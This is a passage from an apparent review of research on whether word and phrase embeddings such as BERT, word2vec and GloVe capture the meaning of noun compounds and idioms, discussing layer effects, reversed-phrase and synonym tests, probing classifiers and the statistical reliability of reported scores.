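Layer choice had one of the largest effects. Using the first processing layer alone gave an average correlation of 0.37 across all the other options. Averaging the last four layers, a common default in work on BERT, never gave a correlation above 0.25, whatever the other options.

This is probably because a word's vector takes in more of the rest of the sentence with each layer. In the first layer, the vector for "flea" still mostly represents the word in general, so it stands out in a sentence about lamps. By the last layers it has absorbed much of that sentence, and the mismatch that reveals an idiomatic compound has faded. If so, the absorbed context that helps late layers tell apart the senses of a word also makes them bad at this comparison.

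If this is right, words with many senses should cause problems, because their general meaning is a blend of those senses. Consistent with this, Miletić and Schulte im Walde found an average correlation of 0.30 over all settings for compounds whose heads have only about two senses in WordNet, roughly double the overall average. Compounds were also easier when their heads were rarer or occurred in few other compounds.

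Early layers don't do best in every comparison. *A Psycholinguistic Analysis of BERT's Representations of Compounds* (2023) used BERT's vectors to estimate how much each word contributes to a compound such as "handgun" and how far the compound's meaning can be recovered from its words. Estimates from the higher layers matched human judgements best, and BERT did better than GloVe. So the best layer depends on the comparison and probably on the type of compound, since "handgun" is written as one word and "flea market" as two.

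In *Quantifying Compositionality of Classic and State-of-the-Art Embeddings*, Guo, Xue and colleagues (2025) looked for additive structure in sentence vectors, without using noun compounds or human ratings. They took 2,458 sentences labelled with concepts such as location, theatre name and film genre, and estimated a vector for each concept. They left out one combination of concepts at a time, rebuilt its average sentence vector by adding up the concept vectors, and measured the cosine between the rebuilt vector and the real one. In SBERT, a version of BERT adapted to whole sentences, the cosine rose to 0.94 in the fourth and fifth of its six layers and dropped to 0.78 in the last, which they interpret as a loss of compositional structure.

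Their baseline, which repeated the procedure with shuffled labels, complicates that reading. It still gave a cosine of 0.83 in the fifth layer but only 0.49 in the last. The real labels therefore beat the shuffled ones by 0.11 in the fifth layer and 0.29 in the last, so by this measure the last layer is the more compositional of the two. On a second measure, how often the real vector was among the five closest to the rebuilt one, the middle layers do score higher, but the largest gap is only 0.66 to 0.59.

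In the same paper, an untrained BERT model shows even more clearly that high cosines can be misleading. Its rebuilt and real vectors had a cosine of 0.988, even with shuffled labels, because its sentence vectors are almost identical to each other. Static vectors gave a lower figure that is easier to interpret. When Guo and colleagues rebuilt word2vec vectors for words like "weightily" from a root and its suffixes, the cosine was 0.44, which was higher than in every shuffled run but left much of the meaning unexplained. The rank correlation in the compound tests avoids the problem of uniformly high cosines because it uses only the order of the scores.

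### The best of 41,496 settings

Miletić and Schulte im Walde chose the best setting and reported its score on the same 280 compounds. That score is likely to be somewhat too high, because the top result among many settings usually owes something to chance. A rank correlation near 0.7 on 280 items has a standard error of about 0.03. If 20 settings were equally good and their errors were independent, the highest score would on average be about 0.06 too high. The real inflation is probably smaller, since many of the 41,496 settings are nearly identical. An error of this size can't explain a rise from 0.37 to 0.71, but it could easily explain the ranking of the top few settings or hide a real gap between BERT and word2vec.

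Some of their checks address other effects of chance. For the settings with ten sentences per compound, they drew the example sentences afresh ten times, and the gap between a setting's highest and lowest correlation averaged only 0.028. Leaving out compounds that BERT splits into odd fragments, such as "gravy train", barely changed the best result. These checks show that the result doesn't depend on particular sentences or a few awkward items, but finding out whether the chosen setting works for new compounds would require testing it on some.

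Cordeiro and colleagues tested whether the best settings for static vectors also worked on compounds that had not been used to choose them. They divided their 180 compounds into five groups of 36, picked the best settings on four groups and used them to predict scores for the fifth, repeating this until every compound had a prediction. Over ten repetitions with different divisions, the correlations were close to those of the best settings overall, though they were less stable for Portuguese. They also applied the settings that had won on the 180 English compounds to 100 new ones. The word2vec vectors scored 0.733 on the new compounds and 0.726 on the original set, so choosing the settings on the original set had not inflated the result.

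For BERT, the closest thing to such a test is a 2025 study of German compounds by Miletić and colleagues, who repeated the English set-up with a German BERT and the 868 rated compounds described in the previous section. German writes a compound as one word, and BERT's usual procedure for splitting long words can cut it in places unrelated to its constituents, so the researchers controlled the splitting to give each constituent its own vector. The early layers again did best, which makes it less likely that the English result came from searching through so many options. But the best German correlations were clearly lower than the English ones. Miletić and colleagues suggest that compounding is more productive in German and that the constituents are therefore more ambiguous, which would fit the finding that ambiguous heads are harder in English.

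In 2026, Jenkins and colleagues trained about 100 static and 100 contextual models on historical text to predict their decade-by-decade ratings of compounds. The static models were competitive with the contextual ones. Models trained on one or a few decades of text agreed with the ratings better than models trained on a whole half-century.

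## Testing vectors with reversed phrases and synonyms

Another way to test a compound's vector is to compare it with the vector of a second phrase and check whether their cosine agrees with how similar people find the phrases. A model can do well on such a test just because phrases with similar meanings often share a word. "Insurance policy" and "insurance plan" mean nearly the same thing, but their vectors would be close even if the model had learned nothing about policies, since both phrases contain "insurance".

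The problem is clearest with averaged static vectors. "Law school" and "school law" contain the same two words, so their averaged vectors are identical and have a cosine of exactly 1. But one is a place to study and the other is a body of rules, and people rate their similarity at only 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1. A stricter test keeps the number of shared words constant, so a model can't use word overlap to tell similar pairs from dissimilar ones.

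### The same two words in reverse order

Yu and Ettinger (2020), in *Assessing Phrasal Representation and Composition in Transformers*, built such a test from BiRD, a set of 3,345 phrase pairs with human similarity ratings. In 410 of these pairs, or 12%, the second phrase is the first one reversed. Here are some examples:

| First phrase | Second phrase | Words in common | Human rating (0 to 1) |
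|---|---|---|---|
| average person | ordinary citizen | 0 | 0.724 |
| average person | person average | 2 | 0.518 |
| adult female | female adult | 2 | 0.812 |
| arms control | control arms | 2 | 0.473 |
| law school | school law | 2 | 0.382 |

Yu and Ettinger tested BERT, RoBERTa (which has an improved training procedure), XLM-RoBERTa (a multilingual version of RoBERTa), DistilBERT (a smaller BERT), and XLNet. They tried five ways of getting a single vector for a phrase, including averaging its token vectors, using only the last word's vector, and using the vector of the special token that represents the whole input. For each layer of each model, they computed Pearson's r between the cosines and the human ratings.

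Averaging the phrase's tokens worked best on the full set, with a correlation of about 0.6 according to Miletić and Schulte im Walde's survey. On the reversed pairs, they report a correlation of about 0.2. Averaging lost its lead there, and many combinations of model and layer scored close to zero. Placing the phrases in sentences from Wikipedia helped a little, but the highest correlation was still below 0.3.

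A correlation falls somewhat when the human ratings in a subset lie closer together than in the full set. This alone could lower 0.6 to 0.2 only if the ratings of the reversed pairs were about a quarter as spread out as those in the full set, but the four in the table already range from 0.38 to 0.81. A more serious worry is that some reversals, such as "person average", are barely English phrases, so raters may have had to guess what they mean.

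In a second experiment, which used neither these ratings nor the cosine, Yu and Ettinger trained a small classifier to decide from two phrase vectors whether the phrases are paraphrases. Accuracy was above 90% when the paraphrases came from a large database and the negative examples were randomly chosen phrases. Yu and Ettinger then built a set of 11,770 pairs in which the two phrases share exactly half their words. "Communication infrastructure", for example, appears with "telecommunications infrastructure" as a paraphrase and with "data infrastructure" as a non-paraphrase. On these pairs, accuracy fell to just above the 50% expected from guessing, and even with sentence context the best model reached only about 60%.

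The models did well on an older test of whether "horse ran" is closer to "gallop" than to "dissolve", and "color ran" closer to "dissolve" than to "gallop". Yu and Ettinger caution that this test has only 16 comparisons and that models may also do well on it by using knowledge of single words. "Horse" alone is probably closer to "gallop" than to "dissolve", so a model could pass without combining "horse" with "ran".

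### Training on sentences that share their words

Models that rely on shared words might learn to combine meanings if they are trained on a task where shared words don't help. Yu and Ettinger (2021), in *On the Interplay Between Fine-tuning and Composition in Transformers*, tested this by fine-tuning the same five models, which means training them further on a new task. The first task used 11,988 sentence pairs from PAWS-QQP, and the models had to learn which pairs were paraphrases. The two sentences in each pair contain almost the same words, whether or not they are paraphrases.

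The models learned the task, with accuracies from 80% for BERT to 91% for XLM-RoBERTa, but this didn't carry over to phrases. For most models, the correlation on the reversed pairs got slightly worse at many layers. The exceptions were mainly XLM-RoBERTa and XLNet, often where the correlation had already been negative.

Yu and Ettinger suspected that the dataset offered a shortcut. Its makers produced many of the sentence pairs by swapping words, and pairs whose words had moved a short distance tended to be paraphrases, while those with longer moves tended not to be. The fine-tuned models' answers followed the same pattern. A simple classifier that received only the distance of the first swap, as a share of sentence length, got 71% of the test pairs right. The reported accuracies don't include a majority baseline, which would be about as high if roughly 70% of the test pairs were non-paraphrases.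 Fine-tuning on the task left BERT's vectors almost unchanged, which is better evidence that the task demanded little.

The second task was to judge the sentiment of 215,154 phrases of various lengths on a five-point scale. Fine-tuning on this task changed BERT's vectors considerably and raised its best correlation on the reversed pairs from about 0.2 to about 0.39. The gain was largest for the special token in the fourth layer. RoBERTa got worse on the reversed pairs after either kind of fine-tuning but improved on the full set, so fine-tuning seems to have made its vectors reflect more strongly which words a phrase contains. Sentiment is also only a small part of meaning. "Law school" and "school law" probably have the same sentiment, so training a model to judge sentiment does little to help it distinguish them.

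### Idiomatic compounds and their synonyms

Reversed pairs test whether a model separates phrases that share words, while synonym pairs test whether it gives similar vectors to phrases that share a meaning but no words. *Probing for idiomaticity in vector space models* (Garcia, Vieira and colleagues, 2021) builds a synonym test from the 280 English and 180 Portuguese compounds whose ratings an earlier section described. It replaces each compound with the synonym annotators suggested most often, such as "brain" for "grey matter", and compares the vectors of the two in the same sentence.

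If a model represents meaning well, the cosine between a compound and its synonym should be high whether the compound is literal or idiomatic. The rank correlation between these cosines and the compositionality ratings should therefore be about 0. A positive correlation means that idiomatic compounds tend to be further from their synonyms than literal ones are. The correlation isn't enough by itself, because random vectors would also give a correlation of about 0.

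Garcia and colleagues also replaced each word separately with a synonym, which turns "wet blanket" into "damp cloak" and "crocodile tears" into "alligator sobs". This preserves the meaning of a literal compound fairly well but destroys that of an idiomatic one, so here the correlation should be clearly positive. These are the English results for compounds in natural sentences:

| Vectors | Synonym of the whole compound (should be about 0) | Synonym of each word (should be well above 0) |
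|---|---|---|
| GloVe (static) | 0.62 | 0.18 |
| ELMo (contextual, older than BERT) | 0.60 | not significant |
| BERT | 0.67 | 0.21 |
| DistilBERT | 0.58 | 0.15 |
| SBERT | 0.43 | 0.20 |
| BERT with a learned vector per compound | 0.30 | 0.39 |

The off-the-shelf models all showed the reverse of the expected pattern, and BERT did no better than GloVe despite using context. The annotators' synonym for "wet blanket" (a person who spoils other people's fun) was "loser". BERT's vectors for "wet blanket" and "loser" had a cosine of 0.77, while those for "wet blanket" and "damp cloak" had a cosine of 0.91. "Loser" is a loose synonym, which may explain part of the gap. "Poison pill", in the sense of an emergency exit, had an average cosine of 0.94 with "pill".

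Shared words probably account for much of the correlation in the first column. Of the 50 English compounds closest to their synonyms, 47 shared a word with them, as "ghost town" does with "abandoned town". A literal compound is more likely to have such a synonym, because its words describe the thing it names. The synonym for "insurance policy" is "insurance plan", for example, while the synonym for "grey matter" is "brain". The test therefore can't fully separate a weakness with idioms from a bias towards shared words, but a model with either fault would miss the meaning of "grey matter".

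The last row of the table shows the largest improvement. Garcia and colleagues trained a single vector for each compound on up to 500 of its contexts and inserted it into BERT, which brought both correlations closer to their targets. This fits the previous section's finding that static models do well when they learn a dedicated vector for each compound.

In *Investigating Idiomaticity in Word Representations*, He, Garcia and colleagues (2024) enlarged the dataset to 32,200 sentences and added a control for vectors that are all close together. In the control, two unrelated words of similar frequency replace the compound, so that "police car" might become "supermarket city". The cosine between the compound and this random phrase becomes the zero point. If the random phrase scores 0.75 and the synonym 0.85 (invented numbers), the synonym covers only 0.10 of the 0.25 between the random phrase's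 score and the maximum of 1, or 40%. They also tested Llama 2, a large language model from Meta, and an embedding model from OpenAI. They concluded that high cosines had made the models look better than they were, and that none of them represented idiomatic meaning accurately.

### Rebuilding a phrase from its parts

The results of *Are Representations Built from the Ground Up?* (Liu and Neubig, 2022) seem to point the other way. Liu and Neubig split each of 823,000 English phrases into its two grammatical parts, such as "green eggs" and "and ham", and tried to predict a model's vector for the whole phrase from its vectors for the parts. Miletić and Schulte im Walde report that adding the two vectors gave an average cosine of 0.92 with the real phrase vector in BERT, and more than 0.99 in the related models RoBERTa and DeBERTa. A weighted sum plus a constant usually did better still.

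High cosines like these are easy to get when a model's vectors all point in roughly the same direction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that every vector has a 10 in its first position and that differences in meaning appear only in the other two:

- "law" is (10, 1, 0) and "school" is (10, 0, 1), so their sum is (20, 1, 1).
- The model's vector for "law school" is (10, −1, −1).
- The cosine between the sum and the phrase vector is 198 / (20.05 × 10.10) = 0.98.
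- Without the first position, the two vectors are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and their cosine is −1.

The part of the vector that carries the meaning is completely wrong, but the cosine is almost 1. Liu and Neubig corrected for this by dividing the prediction error by the error for a randomly chosen phrase. The weighted sum still did best in most cases, but that only shows it beat the other methods they compared.

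A phrase vector can be reconstructed perfectly from its parts and still have the wrong meaning. Adding "gravy" and "train" should not produce the meaning of "gravy train", an easy way of making money, so if a model understood the phrase, its vector would be hard to reconstruct from those two words. Liu and Neubig tested this with human compositionality ratings for 1,001 phrases. They matched idioms with ordinary phrases of the same grammatical form and similar frequency, such as "devil's advocate" with "baker's town", so that a model couldn't score well from frequency alone.

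The rank correlation between the ratings and the ease of reconstruction was −0.02 for BERT's special token, and the highest for any model was 0.19, for RoBERTa. The best model identified an idiom as less compositional than its matched phrase 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When people judged that one part of a phrase contributed more to its meaning, the models' vectors matched that judgment only 44% to 53% of the time. For example, RoBERTa's vector for "noble gas" was closer to "noble" than to "gas".

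All of these figures come from the last layer. Earlier layers might have matched the ratings better, since the last layer did poorly in the search for compositionality in BERT described in the previous section. The choice of layer can't explain Yu and Ettinger's results, because they tested every layer.

### Searching for a meaning in other words

These experiments mostly used models from 2018 to 2020. A more recent test is a search benchmark from Golan Hashiloni, Fadlon and colleagues (2026), in *IdioLink*. It covers 107 English expressions that people use both literally and idiomatically, such as "break the ice". Each expression has 100 short documents, which Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote:

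- 40 use the expression literally.
- 20 use it idiomatically.
- 20 repeat the idiomatic documents with a plain explanation in place of the idiom.
- 20 express the same idea in a separate text that doesn't contain the idiom.

A query is another short text that contains the expression. The correct documents are the 40 literal ones for a literal query and the other 60 for an idiomatic query. The benchmark has 2,140 queries, half literal and half idiomatic, and reserves 75 of the expressions for testing. For 13 of these, three annotators checked every text by hand and made 125 corrections. For the other 62, they reviewed only the texts that a language model had flagged as faulty.

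The benchmark uses two scores, both out of 100. R-Precision is the share of correct documents among the top 60 results for an idiomatic query, or the top 40 for a literal one. The other, nDCG@10, is based on only the first ten results and is higher when correct documents are nearer the top.

Golan Hashiloni and colleagues tested 24 embedding models with between 110 million and 9 billion parameters. They also tested BM25, a standard formula that ranks documents by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. For the embedding models, the table shows the best result on each score, which may come from different models:

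| Search method | R-Precision | nDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|
| BM25, whole query | 36.0 | 59.1 |
| BM25, the expression only | 49.2 | 49.9 |
| Best embedding model, whole query | 37.5 | 58.9 |
| Best embedding model, with both aids | 59.1 | 78.5 |
| Best embedding model after fine-tuning | 60.7 | 85.5 |

Without aids, no embedding model beat BM25 on nDCG@10 and only one beat it on R-Precision. One aid was an instruction that named the expression and asked for documents with the same meaning. The other was averaging only the vectors of the expression's tokens instead of using a vector for the whole query. Each raised scores by about 11 to 15 points on average, and together they added about 22. A model can therefore represent the right sense of "break the ice" in the expression's vectors but lose it when a single vector represents the whole text. Both aids require someone to mark the expression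 in the query.

A program that found the right expression but ignored its sense would score about 50 on this benchmark. Each expression appears in 60 documents, 40 times literally and 20 times idiomatically, so the program's R-Precision would average 33 on idiomatic queries and 67 on literal ones, or 50 overall. The same reasoning gives about 50 for nDCG@10. BM25 with the expression alone scored almost exactly 50 on both measures. Even with both aids, only 6 of the 24 models had an R-Precision above 50. The best models' high nDCG@10 scores show that they often put documents with the right sense at the top, but their lower R-Precision means that they still missed many of the others.

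Fine-tuning helped much more here than in Yu and Ettinger's experiments. Training on 440 queries raised the R-Precision of E5, one of the smallest models, from 20.0 to 55.4 with no aids. None of the test expressions appeared in the training data, so E5 can't have learned their meanings from it. Its vectors may already have contained much of the needed information, and training may have taught it to give that information more weight. Alternatively, E5 may have learned to recognise how Gemini writes each type of document. Golan Hashiloni and colleagues acknowledge that models may exploit such shortcuts in synthetic data, and they don't report how well people do on the same task.

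## Six classification tasks on frozen representations

Cosine similarity compares whole vectors, so it can obscure information about one aspect of a phrase. A probe can learn which parts of the vectors matter for a particular question. In 2019 Shwartz and Dagan trained probes on six classification tasks about phrases, some involving meaning shift and others implicit meaning. They tested three static embeddings (word2vec, GloVe and fastText) and three contextual ones that were then new (ELMo, BERT and OpenAI's first GPT).

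### The six questions

Shwartz and Dagan took the phrases from existing datasets and split each dataset into training, validation and test items in a ratio of roughly 80:10:10. They used the validation items to decide when to stop training. In five of the tasks they also applied a lexical split, based on the word in the last column of the table.

| Task | Example question | Source | Training / validation / test | Split by |
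|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verb-particle constructions | Is "get on" a verb-particle construction in this sentence? | British National Corpus | 919 / 209 / 220 | verb |
| Light verb constructions | Is "make a decision" a light verb construction in this sentence? | British National Corpus | 1,521 / 258 / 383 | verb |
| Literality | Is "flea" literal in "flea market"? | Ratings from Reddy and colleagues, plus a list of literal compounds | 2,529 / 323 / 138 | head |
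| Compound relations | Does "part that makes up body" describe "body part"? | Paraphrases from a 2013 competition | 1,274 / 162 / 130 | head |
| Adjective attributes | Does "hot" refer to temperature in "hot water"? | HeiPLAS, a dataset drawn from WordNet | 837 / 108 / 106 | adjective |
| Phrase type | Which type of phrase, if any, does each word belong to? | STREUSLE, a collection of online reviews | 3,017 / 372 / 376 | none stated |

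Each sentence in the two verb tasks contains one of six common verbs: take, make, have, get, do and give. "We did get on together" has a verb-particle construction, while "Which response did you get on that?" does not. Because the six verbs are divided among three sets, each test score depends on a few verbs at most.

For the literality task, a word counts as literal if its rating is at least 4 and as non-literal if its rating is at most 2, and words in between are excluded. This left only 72 examples of each kind, so Shwartz and Dagan added 3,061 literal ones from a dataset by Stephen Tratz that labels the relation between the nouns in a compound. They skipped compounds labelled "lexicalized" and counted both words of all the others as literal. This probably introduced some errors. *Not a piece of cake* (Shwartz, 2019), a talk about this work, gives "bullet train" as an example of another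 of Tratz's relations, although "bullet" is hardly literal there. To limit the imbalance, Shwartz and Dagan kept at most four literal examples for each non-literal one.

HeiPLAS contains 1,598 adjective-noun phrases with 254 different attributes, too many for a probe to learn from so few phrases. Shwartz and Dagan therefore turned the task into a yes-or-no question about sentences like "loud refers to the volume of thunder". They created up to three false versions of each sentence by swapping in an attribute that occurs elsewhere with the same adjective or noun, such as temperature for "hot argument". They used only attributes that WordNet places far from the right one.

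In the phrase type task, the probe labels each word in a sentence as the start of a phrase of a certain type, the continuation of a phrase, or neither. Shwartz and Dagan left out phrases with a gap, such as "turn the TV off".

The literality, relation and attribute datasets came without sentences, so Shwartz and Dagan added some from Wikipedia. They assumed that the right answer doesn't depend on the sentence. This assumption can fail, for example when "smoking gun" appears in a sentence about a pistol, but they took the human scores as a sign that it mostly holds.

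### Making a wrong paraphrase

The relation task needs paraphrases that are wrong but sound natural. The competition dataset has 356 compounds and 12,446 paraphrases, all written by people and all meant to be right. Shwartz and Dagan made the wrong ones by borrowing from other compounds. The items for "body part" came about as follows:

1. They sampled up to five of the paraphrases that people wrote for "body part", such as "part that makes up body", and labelled them true.
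2. They looked for a compound that shares a word with "body part" and found "car part", which someone had paraphrased as a replacement part bought for a car.
3. They turned this paraphrase into a template, "replacement [head] bought for [modifier]", and filled it with the words of "body part". The result was "replacement part bought for body".
4. They checked that the verb "bought" appears in none of the human paraphrases for "body part" and labelled the new paraphrase false.
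5. They attached a random Wikipedia sentence containing "body part" to each item.

The check in step 4 catches repeated verbs but not synonyms. In an invented example, people describe olive oil only as oil "made" or "extracted" from olives. A template borrowed from "corn oil" could then produce "oil pressed from olives" with the label false, and a model that accepted this correct paraphrase would lose a point. Other paraphrases labeled false are too easy to reject. Shwartz's talk includes "road forecasted for access season" for "access road", which a reader can reject as bad English without considering what the compound means.

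### Embed, encode, predict

All the probes have the same three steps. The first, "embed", gives each word of the sentence its vector from the representation under test. Any paraphrase is embedded separately. For the contextual models, Shwartz and Dagan used either the last layer or a weighted average of all layers, with weights that the probe learned.

The second step, "encode", is optional and uses either a biLSTM or self-attention. A biLSTM is a small network that reads the words in both directions and gives each a new vector that reflects its neighbours. Self-attention extends each word's vector with a weighted average of the sentence's word vectors.

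In the last step, "predict", a classifier receives the vectors of the first and last words of the phrase and of the paraphrase, if there is one. For a relation item with BERT and no encoding, the input is 4 × 768 = 3,072 numbers. The classifier passes them through a layer of 300 units and outputs a probability for each label.

The representations stayed frozen throughout. If training had changed BERT itself, a good score could have meant that BERT learned about phrases from the training items.

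The classifier uses only the first and last words, which puts static embeddings at a disadvantage. Without an encoder, it receives only "part" and "body" from "part that makes up body". From "hot refers to the temperature of tea" it receives "hot" and "tea" but not "temperature", so it can only guess. An encoder could in principle add information about the missing word, but word2vec and GloVe still scored exactly 50% on attributes whichever encoder was used. Contextual embeddings avoid this problem because the vector for "tea" can already reflect "temperature".

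### The scores

For each task except phrase type, Shwartz and Dagan also measured a human reference score. They drew 100 test items, had three crowd workers answer each and took the majority answer. The table gives each representation's score in its best setting, combining figures from the article and Shwartz's talk. Scores are accuracies in percent, except for phrase type.

| Task | Majority baseline | word2vec | GloVe | fastText | ELMo | GPT | BERT | People |
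|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verb-particle constructions | 23.6 | 29.5 | 60.5 | 45.5 | 83.6 | 81.4 | 90.0 | 93.8 |
| Light verb constructions | 43.7 | 68.3 | 74.6 | 56.0 | 75.4 | 82.5 | 81.2 | 83.8 |
| Literality | 72.5 | 72.5 | 80.4 | 74.6 | 79.7 | 87.0 | 91.3 | 91.0 |
| Compound relations | 50.0 | 50.0 | 48.1 | 51.2 | 54.3 | 53.1 | 51.2 | 77.8 |
| Adjective attributes | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 53.8 | 54.7 | 57.5 | 65.1 | 86.4 |
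| Phrase type (F1) | 26.6 | – | 44.0 | – | – | – | 64.8 | – |

The best contextual embeddings came within four points of people on the three tasks about meaning shift, and BERT matched human performance on literality. On the two tasks about implicit meaning, the best model trailed people by 23.5 points on relations and 21.3 on attributes. Shwartz and Dagan concluded that contextual embeddings detect meaning shift well but carry only a weak signal about implicit meaning. They expected closing this gap to take more than training a model to predict words. Other researchers later used the same paraphrase collection to test much larger language models.

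Some of the baselines are misleadingly low. The verb-particle baseline is 23.6% because only that share of the test items has the label that was more common in training. Always choosing the other label would score 76.4%, better than all three static embeddings. For light verbs, the baseline is 43.7% in the article and 25.9% in the talk. If the talk's figure is correct, always choosing the label that was less common in training would score 74.1%, about as good as GloVe and ELMo.

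Matching people here means agreeing with the answer key as often as crowd workers did. The workers agreed with each other only 81% to 86% of the time, depending on the task. They had seen just a short question and a qualification test, while the probes had trained on hundreds or thousands of items from the key. The probes could therefore learn a dataset's conventions, such as what counts as a light verb construction, which the workers had little chance to do.

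The score for phrase type is the F1, which combines precision (the share of the phrases a model marks that are right) and recall (the share of the phrases in the key that it finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a program marks 12 phrases, 6 of them correctly, and the answer key contains 10, its precision is 0.5, its recall is 0.6 and its F1 is about 0.55. BERT's F1 was 64.8 (out of 100), but its results varied widely by phrase type. It was nearly perfect on fixed grammatical phrases such as "a bit" and "any longer", and it got 85% of verb-particle constructions right. It got only 22% of the loosely conventional combinations and 8% of the verbal idioms right, mostly because it didn't mark them as phrases. Shwartz and Dagan inferred that it relied mainly on grammatical cues.

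### Is 54.3% better than guessing?

ELMo's 54.3% on compound relations is the best score of any representation, but the test is too small to separate it from chance. The margin of error at the usual 95% level is

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

where p is the accuracy and n is the number of test items. With the 130 items that the article lists, this gives 8.6 points either way, so the true accuracy could be anywhere from about 46% to 63%.

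The article's count of 130 test items is probably wrong. No whole number of correct answers out of 130 gives 54.3%, but 88 out of 162 does, and all the other relation scores also fit 162. The article lists 162 as the size of the validation set, so it seems to have swapped the test and validation sizes. Hugging Face's *lexcomp-nc-relation*, a public copy of the data, supports this, since its test file is larger than its validation file. With 162 items, the margin is 7.7 points, so the interval around 54.3% still includes 50%.

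A program that guessed at random would get 88 or more of 162 items (54.3%) right about 15% of the time. Choosing the best of several models makes a high score by luck more likely. If six programs guessed independently, the best would score about 55% on average. Distinguishing 54.3% from 50% would require more than 500 test items.

The other comparisons are more reliable. The human score of 77.8% has a margin of error of about 8 points, so even the low end of its range is well above the high end of ELMo's. BERT scored 65.1% on attributes (69 of 106 items), with a margin of error of 9.1 points, which is clearly better than guessing.

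So the relation test gives no evidence that any of the six representations encodes the relation between two nouns, but the probe may have failed to extract information that was there. With BERT and no encoding, the probe had only 1,274 training items to learn more than 900,000 weights in the connections into the 300-unit layer alone. The wrong labels in the key may also have made the task harder.

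### Taking away the phrase or the sentence

To find the source of the models' limited success on implicit meaning, Shwartz and Dagan retrained the best setting for each of the two tasks with parts of the input missing. One version masked the phrase, so that "a wine bar or bistro" became "a something or bistro". Another kept the phrase but dropped the rest of the sentence. Both versions also included the paraphrase, and the last version included only the paraphrase.

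| Input besides the paraphrase | Relations (ELMo), 162 items | Attributes (BERT), 106 items |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase in its sentence | 54.3% (88 right) | 65.1% (69 right) |
| Sentence with the phrase masked | 50.0% (81) | 55.7% (59) |
| Phrase without its sentence | 45.1% (73) | 63.2% (67) |
| Nothing | 45.1% (73) | 59.4% (63) |

The full input did best on both tasks, and Shwartz and Dagan took this to mean that the models draw on several sources. For relations, all four scores are within the margin of error around 50%, so their order means little. For attributes, dropping the sentence lowered the score by only two items, which supports their view that the sentence matters less than the phrase. But masking the phrase lowered it by ten items, while removing the phrase and the sentence together lowered it by only six, so the scores are too noisy for fine distinctions.

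Shwartz and Dagan included the paraphrase-only version to check whether the probe was just rejecting paraphrases that sound unlikely. This version can't settle the question, because the paraphrase contains the words of the original phrase. Someone who reads only "bar where people buy and drink wine" can tell what kind of bar it is and judge whether the description makes sense. A probe that did well on this input might have used fluency or knowledge about wine bars.

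### Detecting a shift without knowing the new meaning

A probe that labels "trip" in "guilt trip" as non-literal has detected that the word's meaning has shifted, but it need not have any information about what the word now means. To look into this, Shwartz and Dagan used each contextual model as a language model and looked at which words it would put in the target word's place. These are the top three for some of their examples:

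| Target word | ELMo | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| "trip" in "train trip" | ride, carriage, journey | travelling, running, journey |
| "trip" in "guilt trip" | tolerance, fest, avoidance | reaction, feeling, attachment |
| "diamond" in "diamond ring" | diamond, wedding, pearl | silver, gold, diamond |
| "diamond" in "diamond wedding anniversary" | customary, royal, sacrifice | royal, 1912, recent |
| "oil" in "snake oil salesman" | auto, egg, hunter | oil, pit, bite |

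BERT's substitutes were reasonable for the literal uses and partly so for "guilt trip", but none of its top five for "diamond wedding" related to a 60th anniversary. The closest guess was ELMo's fifth, "10th", which is the wrong anniversary. For "snake oil", BERT's first choice was "oil", and most of its others completed phrases about real snakes, such as "snake bite" and "snake skin". ELMo's "rogue" and GPT's "charmer" fit better, but as replacements for the whole compound (as in "a rogue salesman"). GPT did worst overall because it reads only the words to the left. After "on a train", its first choice was "to", although the next word in the sentence was "from".

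The results come from a few hand-picked sentences, and a substitute only has to fit the gap. "Royal wedding anniversary" reads naturally in a sentence about a British monarch, so BERT's choice of "royal" doesn't show that it would misunderstand "diamond".

Shwartz and Dagan contrast the models with people interpreting an unfamiliar idiom. They cite a 1999 study of second-language learners in which guessing from context succeeded 57% of the time, compared with 22% for relying on the literal words. In a sentence about a man "robbing the cradle" by dating a 16-year-old, learners reasoned that 16 is too young to date and that babies sleep in cradles. Shwartz and Dagan thought such reasoning was beyond the representations of the time.

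### Learning the words instead of the meaning

A probe can also do well by memorising which label usually goes with a word. According to *Olive Oil is Made of Olives, Baby Oil is Made for Babies*, earlier programs for classifying compound relations seem to have succeeded by learning a few typical words for each relation. In Shwartz's talk, the best program that used only word and compound vectors scored 0.725 on Tratz's compounds when the test compounds were a random sample, 0.458 when their heads were not in the training data, and 0.363 when neither of their words was.

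Shwartz and Dagan's splits prevent training and test items from sharing one of their two words, but the items can still share modifiers in the relation task and nouns in the attribute task.

Falk, Strakatova and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Classification of Attributes in German Adjective-Noun Phrases*, measured how much shared words help. Their classifier had to choose one of 16 attributes for a German phrase. *Tief* ("deep"), for example, expresses perception in "deep voice", intensity in "deep love" and location in "deep lake". They generated up to 232,389 training phrases from GermaNet, the German counterpart of WordNet, and tested on about 700 hand-annotated phrases at a time. About a fifth of the generated phrases had a wrong label. The scores are F1 averaged over the 16 attributes, for the largest training set:

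| Words shared by training and test phrases | fastText | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Nouns | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Adjectives | 0.68 | 0.71 |

Shared adjectives raised BERT's score by more than half and reversed the ranking, so a comparison of static and contextual embeddings can depend on the split. With no shared words, both types still did far better than random guessing, which would score about 0.06, and this suggests that embeddings contain information about attributes. Using a training set about a tenth of the size barely lowered these scores, so vocabulary variety probably matters more than the number of phrases. Shwartz and Dagan's 837 training items, made from a much smaller stock of phrases, may have had too little variety.

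Falk and colleagues argue that memorisation doesn't explain the whole gain from shared adjectives. The number of adjective-attribute combinations that BERT recognised at least once rose from 95 to 105 out of 144, whereas a probe that had learned only each adjective's most common attribute would miss the rarer ones. The models must therefore have used the noun to choose between attributes at least sometimes.

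### Abstract phrases and random labels

Idioms tend to describe abstract things, so a probe can also tell them from literal phrases by abstractness, without memorising words or having any information about idiomaticity. Senaldi, Bizzoni and Lenci (2019), in *What do Neural Networks actually learn, when they learn to identify idioms?*, tested this on Italian and English verb phrases such as "spill the beans" and "eat a sandwich". Raters scored how concrete each phrase was from 1 to 7, and English literal phrases averaged 6.20 and English idioms 2.43.

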